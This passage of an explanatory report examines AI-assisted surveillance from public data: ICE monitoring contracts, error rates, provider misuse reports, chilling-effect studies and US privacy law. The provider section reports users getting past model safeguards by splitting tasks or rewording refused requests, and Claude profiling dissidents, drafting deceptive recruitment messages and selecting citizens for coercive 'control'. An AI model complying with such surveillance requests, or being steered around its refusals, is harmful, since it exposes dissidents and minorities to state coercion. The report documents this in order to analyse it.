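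Repeating the screening adds errors. If the system ran every week and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 41 per cent of the harmless accounts at least once in a year. In practice it would probably keep flagging the same harmless accounts, so fewer people would come under suspicion, but each of them would face it repeatedly.

Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*, reports that ICE awarded the company a $125 million contract to monitor a million people continuously. In its market research, ICE said it wanted to identify "potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior before crime and fraud can materialize". An earlier contract with the defence company CACI, which ran from 2020 to 2025, also required the capacity to monitor a million people.

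The results would depend on how ICE chose the million. Under the CACI contract, ICE wanted to examine "known or suspected crime", so the list may contain far more offenders than a random sample would. With 10,000 real cases instead of 100, the same detection and false alarm rates would produce 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones, so 48 per cent of flags would be correct. When Wilkinson asked about safeguards against misuse, DHS declined to comment on sensitive methods.

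A product such as Zignal scans posts rather than a fixed list of people, so even a tiny error rate would produce many false alarms. At eight billion posts a day, one false alarm per 100,000 posts would mean 80,000 false alarms daily. Filtering by language, place or topic would reduce that number but could also remove real threats.

### Documented misidentifications

The clearest documented mistake involves Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 404 Media documented a raid in which the app misidentified a woman twice. ICE had claimed that the app's results were a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status.

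When DHS published its inventory in January 2026, officers had been using Mobile Fortify for about eight months. FedScoop found that ICE had still not finished its impact assessment or its plans for monitoring the app, and had not set up a process for people to appeal a wrong result. The lack of an appeal process matters most when officers treat a match as conclusive, because the person then has no obvious way to prove the app wrong.

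Mobile Fortify searches official records, so the case does not measure the reliability of open-source tools, and no language model caused the mistake. But face searches of the public web can also return wrong matches, and in 2025 DHS gave a $3.8 million contract to Clearview, which offers such searches.

A single case can't establish an error rate, just as the I-XRAY video can't. There are probably more errors than the known ones, since many people never learn why officers stopped them. ICE doesn't directly notify people whose posts it collects, so they have little chance to correct a mistaken profile.

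### Accuracy, frequency of use and secret programmes

DHS knows more about these systems than it publishes, but it may know less than one would expect. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that, in an earlier inventory, DHS gave performance information for only 16 per cent of the AI uses it had contracted out. In the 2025 inventory, Hendrix found that more than 80 per cent of the risk-management fields appeared to be empty. Some blanks are legitimate because low-risk systems need fewer checks. For the others, an outsider can't tell whether DHS ran the tests without reporting them or never ran them.

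Contracts are just as poor a guide to how often officers use a tool. A licence costs the same however often an investigator uses it, and a large contract may mostly pay for data or staff. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not even establish which of ICE's contracts with Palantir paid for ELITE.

Agencies do not have to disclose everything they use. The DHS inventory covers only unclassified and non-sensitive systems, and an earlier US government audit found that most agencies' inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. A system's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses it. The log that ICE requires for the Pen-Link assistant would show how often investigators used it, but the reported requirements do not oblige ICE to publish the log.

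## Company reports: misuse seen by AI providers

AI companies keep records of how people use their models, and some publish cases from these records. Providers can often see what a user typed, which an agency's purchase contract doesn't show. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, and Anthropic also publishes them regularly. The reports describe what some people tried to do, but not how many people try it.

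### How a provider notices misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company learns of suspicious activity from automated detection tools, the staff who enforce its rules, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then study the accounts involved, try to work out who is behind them, and ban the accounts.

Investigating one account often leads companies to others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links two Chinese cases because their users reached Claude through the same point in a commercial network that hides people's locations. Companies also share tips with each other. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya and began investigating a Russian operation after a lead from Meta.

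Providers can rarely identify misuse from a single request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places requests such as translating a text or modifying code in a "gray zone", because they could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour. A user can exploit the ambiguity of single requests by dividing a project into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the user split up the work.

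### Why the cases are not rates

Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. OpenAI calls its October 2025 account of Chinese users a "limited snapshot". Reports also differ in subject. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, covers two influence campaigns, but this doesn't mean that requests for surveillance had stopped.

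Counts of banned accounts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber operations between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many it missed. If detection improves, bans can rise even while misuse falls. Suppose 10,000 accounts misuse a model in one year and the company catches 4 per cent of them, or 400. If 8,000 accounts misuse it the next year and the company catches 10 per cent, or 800, the number of bans doubles although misuse has fallen by a fifth.

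### OpenAI's cases, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. The users were promoting the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant, a program supposed to analyse posts from X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms. One purpose was to find calls to attend protests about human rights in China and report them to the Chinese authorities.

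The users asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches, correct code and proofread claims that the program's findings had reached Chinese embassies and agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. These claims came from sales material, whose writers had a reason to exaggerate. ChatGPT apparently did none of the monitoring. The code mostly referred to a small version of Llama, an open model from Meta. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not tell whether anyone had used the program.

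Later that year, OpenAI banned two users who had asked ChatGPT for help with similar proposals, though not to carry out the surveillance itself. One was planning a "probe" to scan six social networks for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. The other, who probably had links to a government body, described a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk.

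Other users did investigate particular targets. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the answers. These cases do not show whether it could have found the answers if they had been public.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who posed as a consulting firm and had ChatGPT draft emails offering paid work to US state officials and policy analysts. For one email, they gave the model screenshots of the target's LinkedIn profile to personalise the message. They also got help installing face-swapping software. The approach resembles the personalised emails in the phishing trials. OpenAI could not establish whether the users had sent any emails, and it found no evidence of replies.

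OpenAI's best-supported case, in the same report, concerns a user associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

The user's other reports described 300 people working on influence operations in one province and the use of AI for monitoring and profiling. OpenAI could check some of the details. A hashtag named in the Takaichi report had appeared on several platforms that October, and a false obituary of a living dissident had spread in 2023, much as the user described. These matches make the account more credible, but they do not confirm the staffing figures.

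OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system. They asked the model to outline another monitoring system, which would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos and send alerts. The model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it. OpenAI banned these accounts too.

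### Anthropic's cases from 2026

In most of OpenAI's surveillance cases, ChatGPT wrote about monitoring or helped build tools for it. Anthropic found users who had Claude do some of the surveillance itself. The table shows six of Anthropic's cases, all ending in bans.

| Suspected user | What Claude did | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Profiled Uyghurs in Syria and helped to recruit informants | Conversations with targets |
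| Chinese religious affairs intelligence office | Compiled files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Daily reports |
| Chinese police and state security offices | Wrote briefings on dissidents and selected ten citizens for "control" | Daily use |
| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Built surveillance software and analysed 155,216 tweets, naming 39 opposition accounts | Software in use |
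| S2T, a commercial intelligence company, or someone acting for it | Sorted social media users by location, social group and politics | Pilot |
| Consultant probably working for Mali's state intelligence service | Designed a phone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards | Deployed |

The Syrian case went furthest beyond reading posts and towards acting on them. The operator used other software to copy messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. Claude then matched accounts belonging to the same person and looked for people who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. The operator also noted which people had relatives in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten.

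The operator spoke no Arabic. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an expert who checked the deception for mistakes. It declined to help with covert interrogation or to create fake identities on a large scale.

In one of the police cases, Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. After the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens. The proposed measures included stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning and monitoring their movements. Separately, a state security bureau asked for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

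Some cases elsewhere in the report are closer to ordinary OSINT. A Chinese-speaking group ran 13 agents on a schedule to download material from public US military and government websites, and a separate program summarised and scored it. An Iranian user compiled a list of US military personnel from captions on public photographs. Not all such users are governments. Anthropic linked one operation to an exiled Iranian opposition group, which had impersonated a real activist to talk to people in Iran and then built psychological profiles of dozens of them.

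### What the models added

In these cases, Claude mainly supplied labour and skills that the users lacked. The Malian consultant did not have to hire engineers, and the operator in the Syrian case did not need an interpreter.

Anthropic reports that the religious affairs unit went from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. This would save a great deal of labor, but the company doesn't say how many analysts the unit used before or how good the investigations are. Even the most accurate agents in trials with consenting participants got some facts wrong, and the people described in these files would have no chance to correct the errors.

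### Fraud and extortion

The most serious criminal cases start with stolen data rather than public web pages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude's programming tool. The full report also includes a criminal who used Claude to profile victims from data stolen from infected computers.

In 2026, Anthropic banned several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. The banned users took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They then posted the data on a public website to press the company to pay.

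One of the affiliates also combined several leaked French databases into a searchable service, alongside a shop for stolen payment cards that included a map of the victims' addresses. This is the mosaic effect applied to stolen data, because a card number is more useful to a fraudster who also knows the owner's address and bank details.

Public information plays a smaller part in the scams that providers have reported. One network described by OpenAI looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their posts about golf. Another pretended to be lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. The FBI issued a public warning about that scheme, which it said targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

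Such outside confirmation is rare. For most scams, OpenAI relies on what the scammers typed and can't verify how much they earned. The phishing trials showed that an agent can research victims for a few cents each, but these reports give little evidence that criminals commonly use agents this way.

### What the companies forbid

Anthropic's policy prohibits surveillance and profiling without consent, which the company says includes scoring activists, journalists and dissidents or building dossiers on them. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the Chinese users broke a second rule by hiding their location.

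In February 2025, Axios quoted OpenAI's policies as prohibiting "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals". Later that year, OpenAI banned users linked to Chinese government bodies, citing its policies on national security uses.

The word "unauthorized" leaves open whose authorisation counts. A Chinese police officer who monitors a dissident may well have his government's permission, but OpenAI would still ban him. In practice, the company has to judge which governments' surveillance is legitimate. OpenAI acknowledges a political purpose, contrasting "democratic AI" with authoritarian regimes' use of AI to control their citizens.

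Its surveillance cases all concern China, while Anthropic's chapter on surveillance covers China, Iran, Mali and one commercial supplier. Western agencies can also use commercial models for sensitive work, as US immigration authorities do to extract addresses for ELITE. But they can buy access openly, and reports about banned accounts contain little about what approved customers do.

### What providers cannot see

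Banning a user cuts off access only to that provider's models. The Malian system runs on local models, so Anthropic could stop the consultant from using Claude but could not switch the system off. The developer of an open model normally does not see how people use it. Users can also divide a project between models, so a provider may see only the least incriminating part. In the "Peer Review" case, ChatGPT received the sales pitches and the faulty code, but the code referred to a private model for the monitoring.

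Some records are missing even when a company runs the model itself. In a case involving virus research, Anthropic found a platform that had hidden its users' requests by sending them through a service that does not keep their content.

Providers also rarely see one another's customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes the company as "one AI company among many". Anthropic says the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, which gave it an unusual view of how those customers used AI. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese army, asked whether a tracked person was behaving abnormally in footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Others were building a police system that compared people's movements with police records. All of them thought they were using a Chinese model, so American companies' reports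 probably miss much work of this kind.

The companies also have an interest in looking good. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it, but it gives no counts, and any scams it failed to recognise would be missing from the estimate. Anthropic found no surveillance cases involving its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards may have worked, or Anthropic may have failed to detect the misuse. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot and DeepSeek, the companies it accuses.

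Admissions of failure are more convincing, because they make the company look worse. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards let through many of the Iranian units' requests for surveillance software, and that in one Chinese case Claude complied over many sessions without intervention. Independent evidence is better still, and the S2T case has some. The behaviour Anthropic observed closely matched a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in leaked Colombian military files and reported on in 2023.

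## Theory and behavioural studies: what harm comes from combining public facts

Anthropic's rules forbid building dossiers on dissidents, although much of what goes into such dossiers is public. A serious objection to treating the compiling of public facts as wrong in itself is that reading one public page harms nobody, and neither does reading a second. Nobody has a duty to forget the first page before opening the second, so it is hard to see how reading fifty could be wrong. If someone later uses the facts for blackmail, the law can punish the blackmail.

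A ban on combining public facts would also hurt people with good reasons to do it. Reporters compare company registers with government contracts to find corruption. Investigators match videos of an air strike to work out where it hit. Someone who receives anonymous threats may need to find out who is sending them.

Anyone who raises the objection has to defend outcomes like the one in this invented case. Ruth, a nurse, is organising a union at the hospital in Marrowby and has not told her managers. She once commented on a newspaper article about nurses' pay. A friend posted a photograph of her at a barbecue with a union official. The community centre's online calendar lists a room in her name every Thursday, and her running club's results show that she stopped racing on Thursdays in the same month. A manager has an agent search for public information on all 600 employees, and it reports that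 Ruth is probably organising a union.

### The loss of practical obscurity

One reply is that Ruth has lost her practical obscurity, the protection that came from the effort of gathering public facts. No manager would have spent months reading club results for 600 people. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile, and at that rate the whole search would cost at most $2,400. *Stop the Chill* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the same point about the police, whose use of social media long depended on how much their staff could read.

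This explains why the problem has become urgent, but not why anyone should preserve the old protection. The difficulty of finding and combining public facts also hid corrupt officials, and it did little to stop a manager who already suspected Ruth. The argument for preserving the protection is stronger when it is based on what people relied on. When the running club published its results, almost nobody outside the club would read them, so Ruth had no reason to object, and she cannot now go back and do so.

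### When facts form a mosaic

A different reply, based on the mosaic effect, is that the agent produced a new fact, because no page states that Ruth is organising a union. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who built the IcebergExplorer profiling agent, describe someone who posts a conference's acceptance email with the name covered and says it is for their first paper. Another post reveals their city, which has only one university. The conference's public list of papers then reveals the covered name.

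The weakness of this argument is that all investigation combines facts to learn something new. A historian who compares two letters also learns something that neither contains, so revealing something new cannot alone distinguish a harmful file from good research.

It is also hard to say when a mosaic has formed. Suppose 2 per cent of the hospital's staff are organising a union, and each of the four clues is three times as common among organisers as among other employees. If the clues are independent, each one triples the odds, which start at 2 to 98:

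| Clues found | Odds | Chance that the employee is organising |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 98 | 2% |
| One | 6 to 98 | 6% |
| Two | 18 to 98 | 16% |
| Three | 54 to 98 | 36% |
| Four | 162 to 98 | 62% |

No single clue turns harmless facts into a sensitive one. A better test is to compare the probability a reader could give the sensitive fact after seeing only the most revealing page with the probability the whole file supports, here 6 per cent and 62 per cent. How large the gap has to be depends on what the reader might do, since a ruthless manager may act on a 36 per cent chance. The test also has a practical flaw, because someone has to compile the file before they can tell whether compiling it is dangerous.

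The last row also shows a harm to employees who are not organising anything. The manager would wrongly suspect 38 of every 100 employees who match all four clues.

### The setting a fact came from

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a fact can still deserve protection after it becomes public. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that every setting has norms about which information people may gather there and whom they may pass it to. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she adds that people care most about whether information flows appropriately, and that privacy is not a right to control information or keep it secret.

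Chen, Zhang and colleagues judge a flow of information by five features from Nissenbaum's theory: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. The community centre tells residents about Ruth's booking so that they can find a free room. When the manager's agent copies the entry, the information and its subject stay the same, but the recipient is now Ruth's employer, who uses it to judge her loyalty. On Nissenbaum's account, that change makes the copying wrong, even though the calendar was open to everyone.

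Chen, Zhang and colleagues analysed 2,159 comments on a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled information on students. Many commenters felt violated and helpless, even though names and schools were often already public. This evidence is limited because people who comment on such a post are probably more upset than average, and because a language model helped sort the comments.

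*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique of Nissenbaum's theory, describes it as a dominant theory of privacy, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. The theory's main difficulty is that people disagree about the norms. Ruth wrote her comment about pay so that strangers could read it, and it is unclear why her manager should be the exception. Norms also change. If most employers start to monitor their staff's posts, employees may come to expect it, and an appeal to custom would then support the manager. Nissenbaum calls public surveillance an injustice, but showing this requires an argument about which norms deserve to survive.

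Her reply answers the objection better than the other two, because we can use it to condemn the manager's file without condemning all research. Someone still has to decide each disputed case.

### Wikipedia traffic after the 2013 disclosures

Ruth's colleagues might stop commenting on pay just because they suspect the hospital keeps files. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because researchers have to count what people did not write or read. In 1978 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote a leading account of the theory, called its assumptions about behaviour "most likely unprovable".

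In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed how extensively the US National Security Agency (NSA) monitored the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used the disclosures as a natural experiment. He counted monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects from a government list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average monthly views were about 19 per cent lower after the disclosures.

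A simple average could reflect a decline that had already begun, so Penney also fitted two straight lines, one for the months before the disclosures and one for those after:

views = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × month + *b*₂ × after + *b*₃ × months since June 2013 + error

*After* is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, *b*₁ is the original monthly trend, *b*₂ is the sudden jump or fall, and *b*₃ is the change in the trend. Penney left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had raised its views from a typical 72,000 a month to as many as 1.2 million. Views of the other 47 articles fell suddenly by about 24 per cent. Their monthly views had been growing by 41,421 a month before the disclosures, and shrank by 26,092 a month afterwards.

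Traffic to Wikipedia as a whole also fell that June, so the comparison with other articles matters more than the fall itself.

| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concern | −26% |
| 23 articles on domestic security agencies and related subjects | −19% (not statistically significant) |
| 34 articles on infrastructure | −2% (not statistically significant) |
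| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

The fall in traffic to the security articles may be real, although it was not statistically significant and Penney treats them as unaffected. It was only seven percentage points smaller than the fall for the articles he compared them with. When he corrected for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the gap widened, with falls of 7 per cent for the security articles and 25 per cent for the others. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the statistical method.

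### The dispute over Penney's result

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's study in a lawsuit against the NSA. The most detailed criticism is in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (Salzberg, 2019), by a statistician whom the US government paid to review the study. Salzberg found that views of 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013, and that total views, excluding the Hamas article, were highest in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. He mainly objects that Penney's method assumes a break in June and would find one even if the decline had started earlier.

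Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, responds that single articles fluctuate too much to judge by their peaks. He also tested breaks in March, April and May, and June fitted the data better in 46 of 48 comparisons. The comparisons reused many of the same articles, so they are far from independent. The bombing could also have exaggerated the result, because unusually high traffic in April raises the end of the first line and makes the fall to the second line look larger.

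Salzberg also found that views had recovered by 2015–2018. This is weak evidence, because his later figures include views from mobile phones and Penney's do not. The missing mobile views also affect Penney's claim of a lasting decline. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's careful method but notes that readers were moving from computers to phones, which would reduce the views he counted.

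Some readers probably did avoid the sensitive articles that summer. An earlier study of Google searches, by Marthews and Tucker, found a smaller fall of about 5 per cent for sensitive terms. The evidence for a permanent effect is much weaker. Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* describes a 20 per cent drop immediately after the disclosures, but that figure is close to Penney's before-and-after average, not his estimate of the sudden fall. Penney also could not tell whether readers found the same information elsewhere.

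### What people say and what they do

The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff tested how reminders of surveillance affect what people say online, rather than what they read. In January 2015 she randomly chose 121 of 255 American adults to read reminders that the NSA monitors citizens online. She then showed all 255 an invented Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State and asked how likely they were to like it, share it, comment on it or write their own post.

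The reminders had no overall effect on people's willingness to speak. Their effect depended both on whether participants considered surveillance justified and on whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Among most participants, those who had seen the reminders and felt outnumbered were less willing to speak, but the people who most firmly opposed surveillance did not change. In Slate (2016), Stoycheff calls the results "quite literally, chilling" and says that surveillance suppresses the ideas of people on the fringes of society. Those claims are too strong for a three-way interaction among 255 people who only imagined what they would post.

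Festic, Buchi and colleagues ran a longer test in which 827 people received accounts of digital surveillance at random over six weeks. The accounts made them less comfortable about sharing opinions and looking for information online. This is better evidence of a causal effect, but it still relies on people reporting how they feel. Surveys of habits also depend on memory. According to Daoust-Braun and colleagues (2026), a majority of Swiss internet users say they hold back online at least occasionally.

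Such answers may overstate the effect. In many studies, people say they care about privacy but then give it up, which researchers call the privacy paradox. When Penney asked his 415 survey participants how likely they were to avoid the terrorism topics if they knew the government was watching, even their answers averaged only 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

In a survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan (Karpa, 2025), some participants read a reminder of government surveillance before seeing politically sensitive questions. The reminder lowered the response rate to those questions by about three percentage points, and a promise of privacy made no difference. People who followed foreign media reacted most. The effect is small, but the study measured what people did rather than what they predicted they would do. It could also understate the total effect of surveillance,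 because many people in Kazakhstan may already assume that the state is watching.

None of these studies tested agents that compile public posts. Penney and Stoycheff studied reactions to the NSA, which also intercepted private traffic. People may worry less about public posts because they chose to publish them, or more because the posts carry their names.

### Who is exposed, and who holds the file

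Averages also hide differences between people. A citizen with a secure job risks little by criticising immigration raids, while a student on a visa could lose the right to stay. The studies of general internet users are therefore weak evidence about the people whom US immigration agencies monitor. Penney reports in *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (Slate, 2017) that women and younger people in a later survey were less likely to take steps to defend themselves against online threats.

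The groups at risk of political surveillance change with the government, so a supporter of one monitoring programme could become a target of the next. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that in 2021 the US Postal Service tracked right-wing accounts on Parler and Telegram that discussed protests against lockdowns. By 2025 the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme was aimed at foreign students.

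A file also gives its holder power before anyone uses it. The manager knows about Ruth's union, but Ruth does not know about the file, so she cannot correct it or prepare a defence. He could wait until she is late for work and give that as the reason for dismissing her. The operator in Anthropic's Syrian case gained the same kind of power by noting who had relatives in Xinjiang.

Some critics believe that governments want people to know they are being watched. Schneier on Security's *Chilling Effects of Trump's War on Free Speech* argues that fear produces conformity as well as silence, and can therefore change a society without a popular mandate. The experiments offer limited support for the claim that fear produces conformity and silence, since Stoycheff's participants held back mainly when they thought they were in the minority. The experiments provide no evidence about what any government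 intends.

### Using the same methods on officials

Ruth could also use an agent. Suppose the company register shows that the hospital's director owns part of a firm that supplies temporary nurses, and the hospital's accounts show that its payments to the firm have doubled. These facts also form a mosaic, and practical obscurity had protected the director as it had protected Ruth.

Contextual integrity explains why Ruth's search is easier to defend. Company registers exist partly so that strangers can check who profits from a contract, and the director is spending public money. The same reasoning rules out adding to the file a school newsletter that names the director's daughter, because the newsletter has no such purpose and would reveal nothing about the contract.

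The dispute over Paigelynn Gonyea's post about an ICE agent depends on a similar distinction. Publishing the name of an agent who killed someone helps the public hold the agency responsible. Publishing his home address, which Gonyea denies doing, would mainly help people who wanted to threaten him.

This use of open sources is the best argument against a general ban on combining public facts. With cheap agents, a local newspaper could check contracts it never had the staff to read. A wrong match would still harm an innocent official, so reporters need to verify matches as carefully as any other investigator.

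Even with cheaper analysis, ICE has an advantage over the reporters who investigate it. It can compare a person's posts with police records, commercial data and its own databases, while a reporter usually has only what the agency publishes or a court releases. In the Navalny case, Bellingcat overcame this lack of access by buying leaked records.

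## Court rulings and laws on gathering public data

In the United States, anyone can generally collect and combine public information unless a law forbids it. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an organisation needs a legal basis to do either, even if the information is on the open web. Intelligence agencies have wide freedom under both systems. Most of the relevant law is older than AI agents, and the leading cases concern location records, face searches and police files.

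### The ruling behind practical obscurity

The phrase "practical obscurity" comes from the 1989 US Supreme Court case *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A CBS reporter had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Any arrests or convictions might already have been public in courthouse records. The Court still allowed the FBI to withhold its summary, because it saw a large difference between searching courthouses across the country and getting the same information from one computer.

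The justices thus accepted that a compilation of public facts can invade privacy even when the separate facts do not. But they were interpreting the Freedom of Information Act, which determines what federal agencies must release, so the ruling does not stop a company from compiling the same file or the FBI from using its own. The ruling also denied the file to journalists who were investigating a government contractor.

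### From a GPS tracker to Google's location records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not by companies or private individuals. Police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

In the 1970s and 1980s, the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect records people had given to a bank or phone company, or their movements on public roads. Three later cases narrowed those rules.

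| Case | What police obtained | Why it was a search |
|---|---|---|
| *Jones* (2012) | 28 days of a car's movements | Police had attached a GPS tracker to private property; five justices also saw an invasion of privacy |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Seven days of phone-mast records | They revealed the whole of a person's movements |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Two hours of Google location records | People reasonably expect phone location data to be private |

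The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from a credit union robbery in Virginia. Police looking for the robber obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users near the building, then longer records for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

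On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that this was a search. Google could place a phone within about 20 metres and logged its position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 times in *Carpenter*. The government argued that two hours of data reveal little and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the feature on. The majority replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist can be private, and that Google repeatedly prompts users to enable the feature without explaining how much it records. According to The National Law Review, Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion and four colleagues joined it. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result and would have relied on property rights.

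The Court left open whether the police had acted lawfully, and an appeals court must now determine whether their warrant was specific enough. The ruling's immediate effect may also be small, because Google has kept these records on users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

### Why public posts are still open to the police

In *Chatrie*, the majority reasoned that phone users do not really share their location with Google, because they do not particularly want the company to see it. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, reduce the ruling to whether the data is highly sensitive and whether the user shared it so that the recipient could use it. A profile of someone's politics drawn from their public posts may be highly sensitive, but that person wanted others to read the posts.

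There is still an argument for protecting public posts. In *Jones* and *Carpenter*, justices reasoned that people did not expect constant tracking partly because it had once been too expensive. Reading everything a person had written online in ten years was once too expensive too. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, the legal scholar Solove (2026) concludes from *Chatrie* that gathering an "exhaustive chronicle" of someone's life is enough to trigger the Fourth Amendment, and that people can expect some privacy even in public.

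Other parts of the opinion make this harder to apply to posts. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to exempt short periods of tracking, partly because nobody could say whether the limit should be two hours or six days. Reading one public post is clearly not a search, so a judge who wanted to protect collections of posts would similarly have to decide whether it takes fifty or five hundred to make one. The Supreme Court has never held that compiling public posts is a search.

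### Data that the government buys

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police compelled companies to provide data. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out that neither case decided whether an agency may buy similar data from a willing seller. Solove answers "Maybe" when asked whether such purchases are still legal.

Laperruque and Ringrose argue that payment should make no difference. If using an ordinary app does not amount to sharing one's movements with the government, the app maker's sale of location data does not change what the user agreed to. Agencies can reply that the government compels nobody when it buys a product on the open market. ICE also claims that location data raises no Fourth Amendment concerns if it is tied to an advertising identifier instead of a phone number. That claim is weak because a phone that spends every night at one address is easy to link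 to a person.

A court may not settle the matter soon. People can't challenge an agency's purchase of their data until they discover it, and agencies rarely disclose these purchases. Litigation can also be slow. Chatrie's case is still going on more than seven years after the warrant.

ODNI issued a framework for intelligence agencies on commercially available information in May 2024. It requires extra care with sensitive data about Americans. An agency has to document why it needs the data, consider how the seller obtained it, and restrict access, but no judge has to approve the purchase. The framework does not cover ICE, which is not one of the 18 organisations that ODNI coordinates.

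The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop government agencies from buying much of the data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by its own agencies.

The next opportunity for reform is the renewal of Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. These often include Americans' messages, which agencies can search without a warrant. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance already approved can continue until March 2027, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). The group supports the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, which would require warrants for such searches. A 2023 bill with the same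 name would also have restricted agencies' purchases of data.

In mid-November, Congress had still not decided whether to renew Section 702. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to renew it through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants a quick renewal. He expects the Democratic majority that takes over in January to insist on a very different law.

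### Records of protected speech

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise First Amendment rights such as speech, religion and assembly. ICE's daily logs of criticism appear to be the kind of record Congress meant to forbid. But an agency may keep such records if they are pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity, and ICE describes its monitoring as a search for threats. The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, so a student on a visa cannot rely on it. It does not apply to state or local police.

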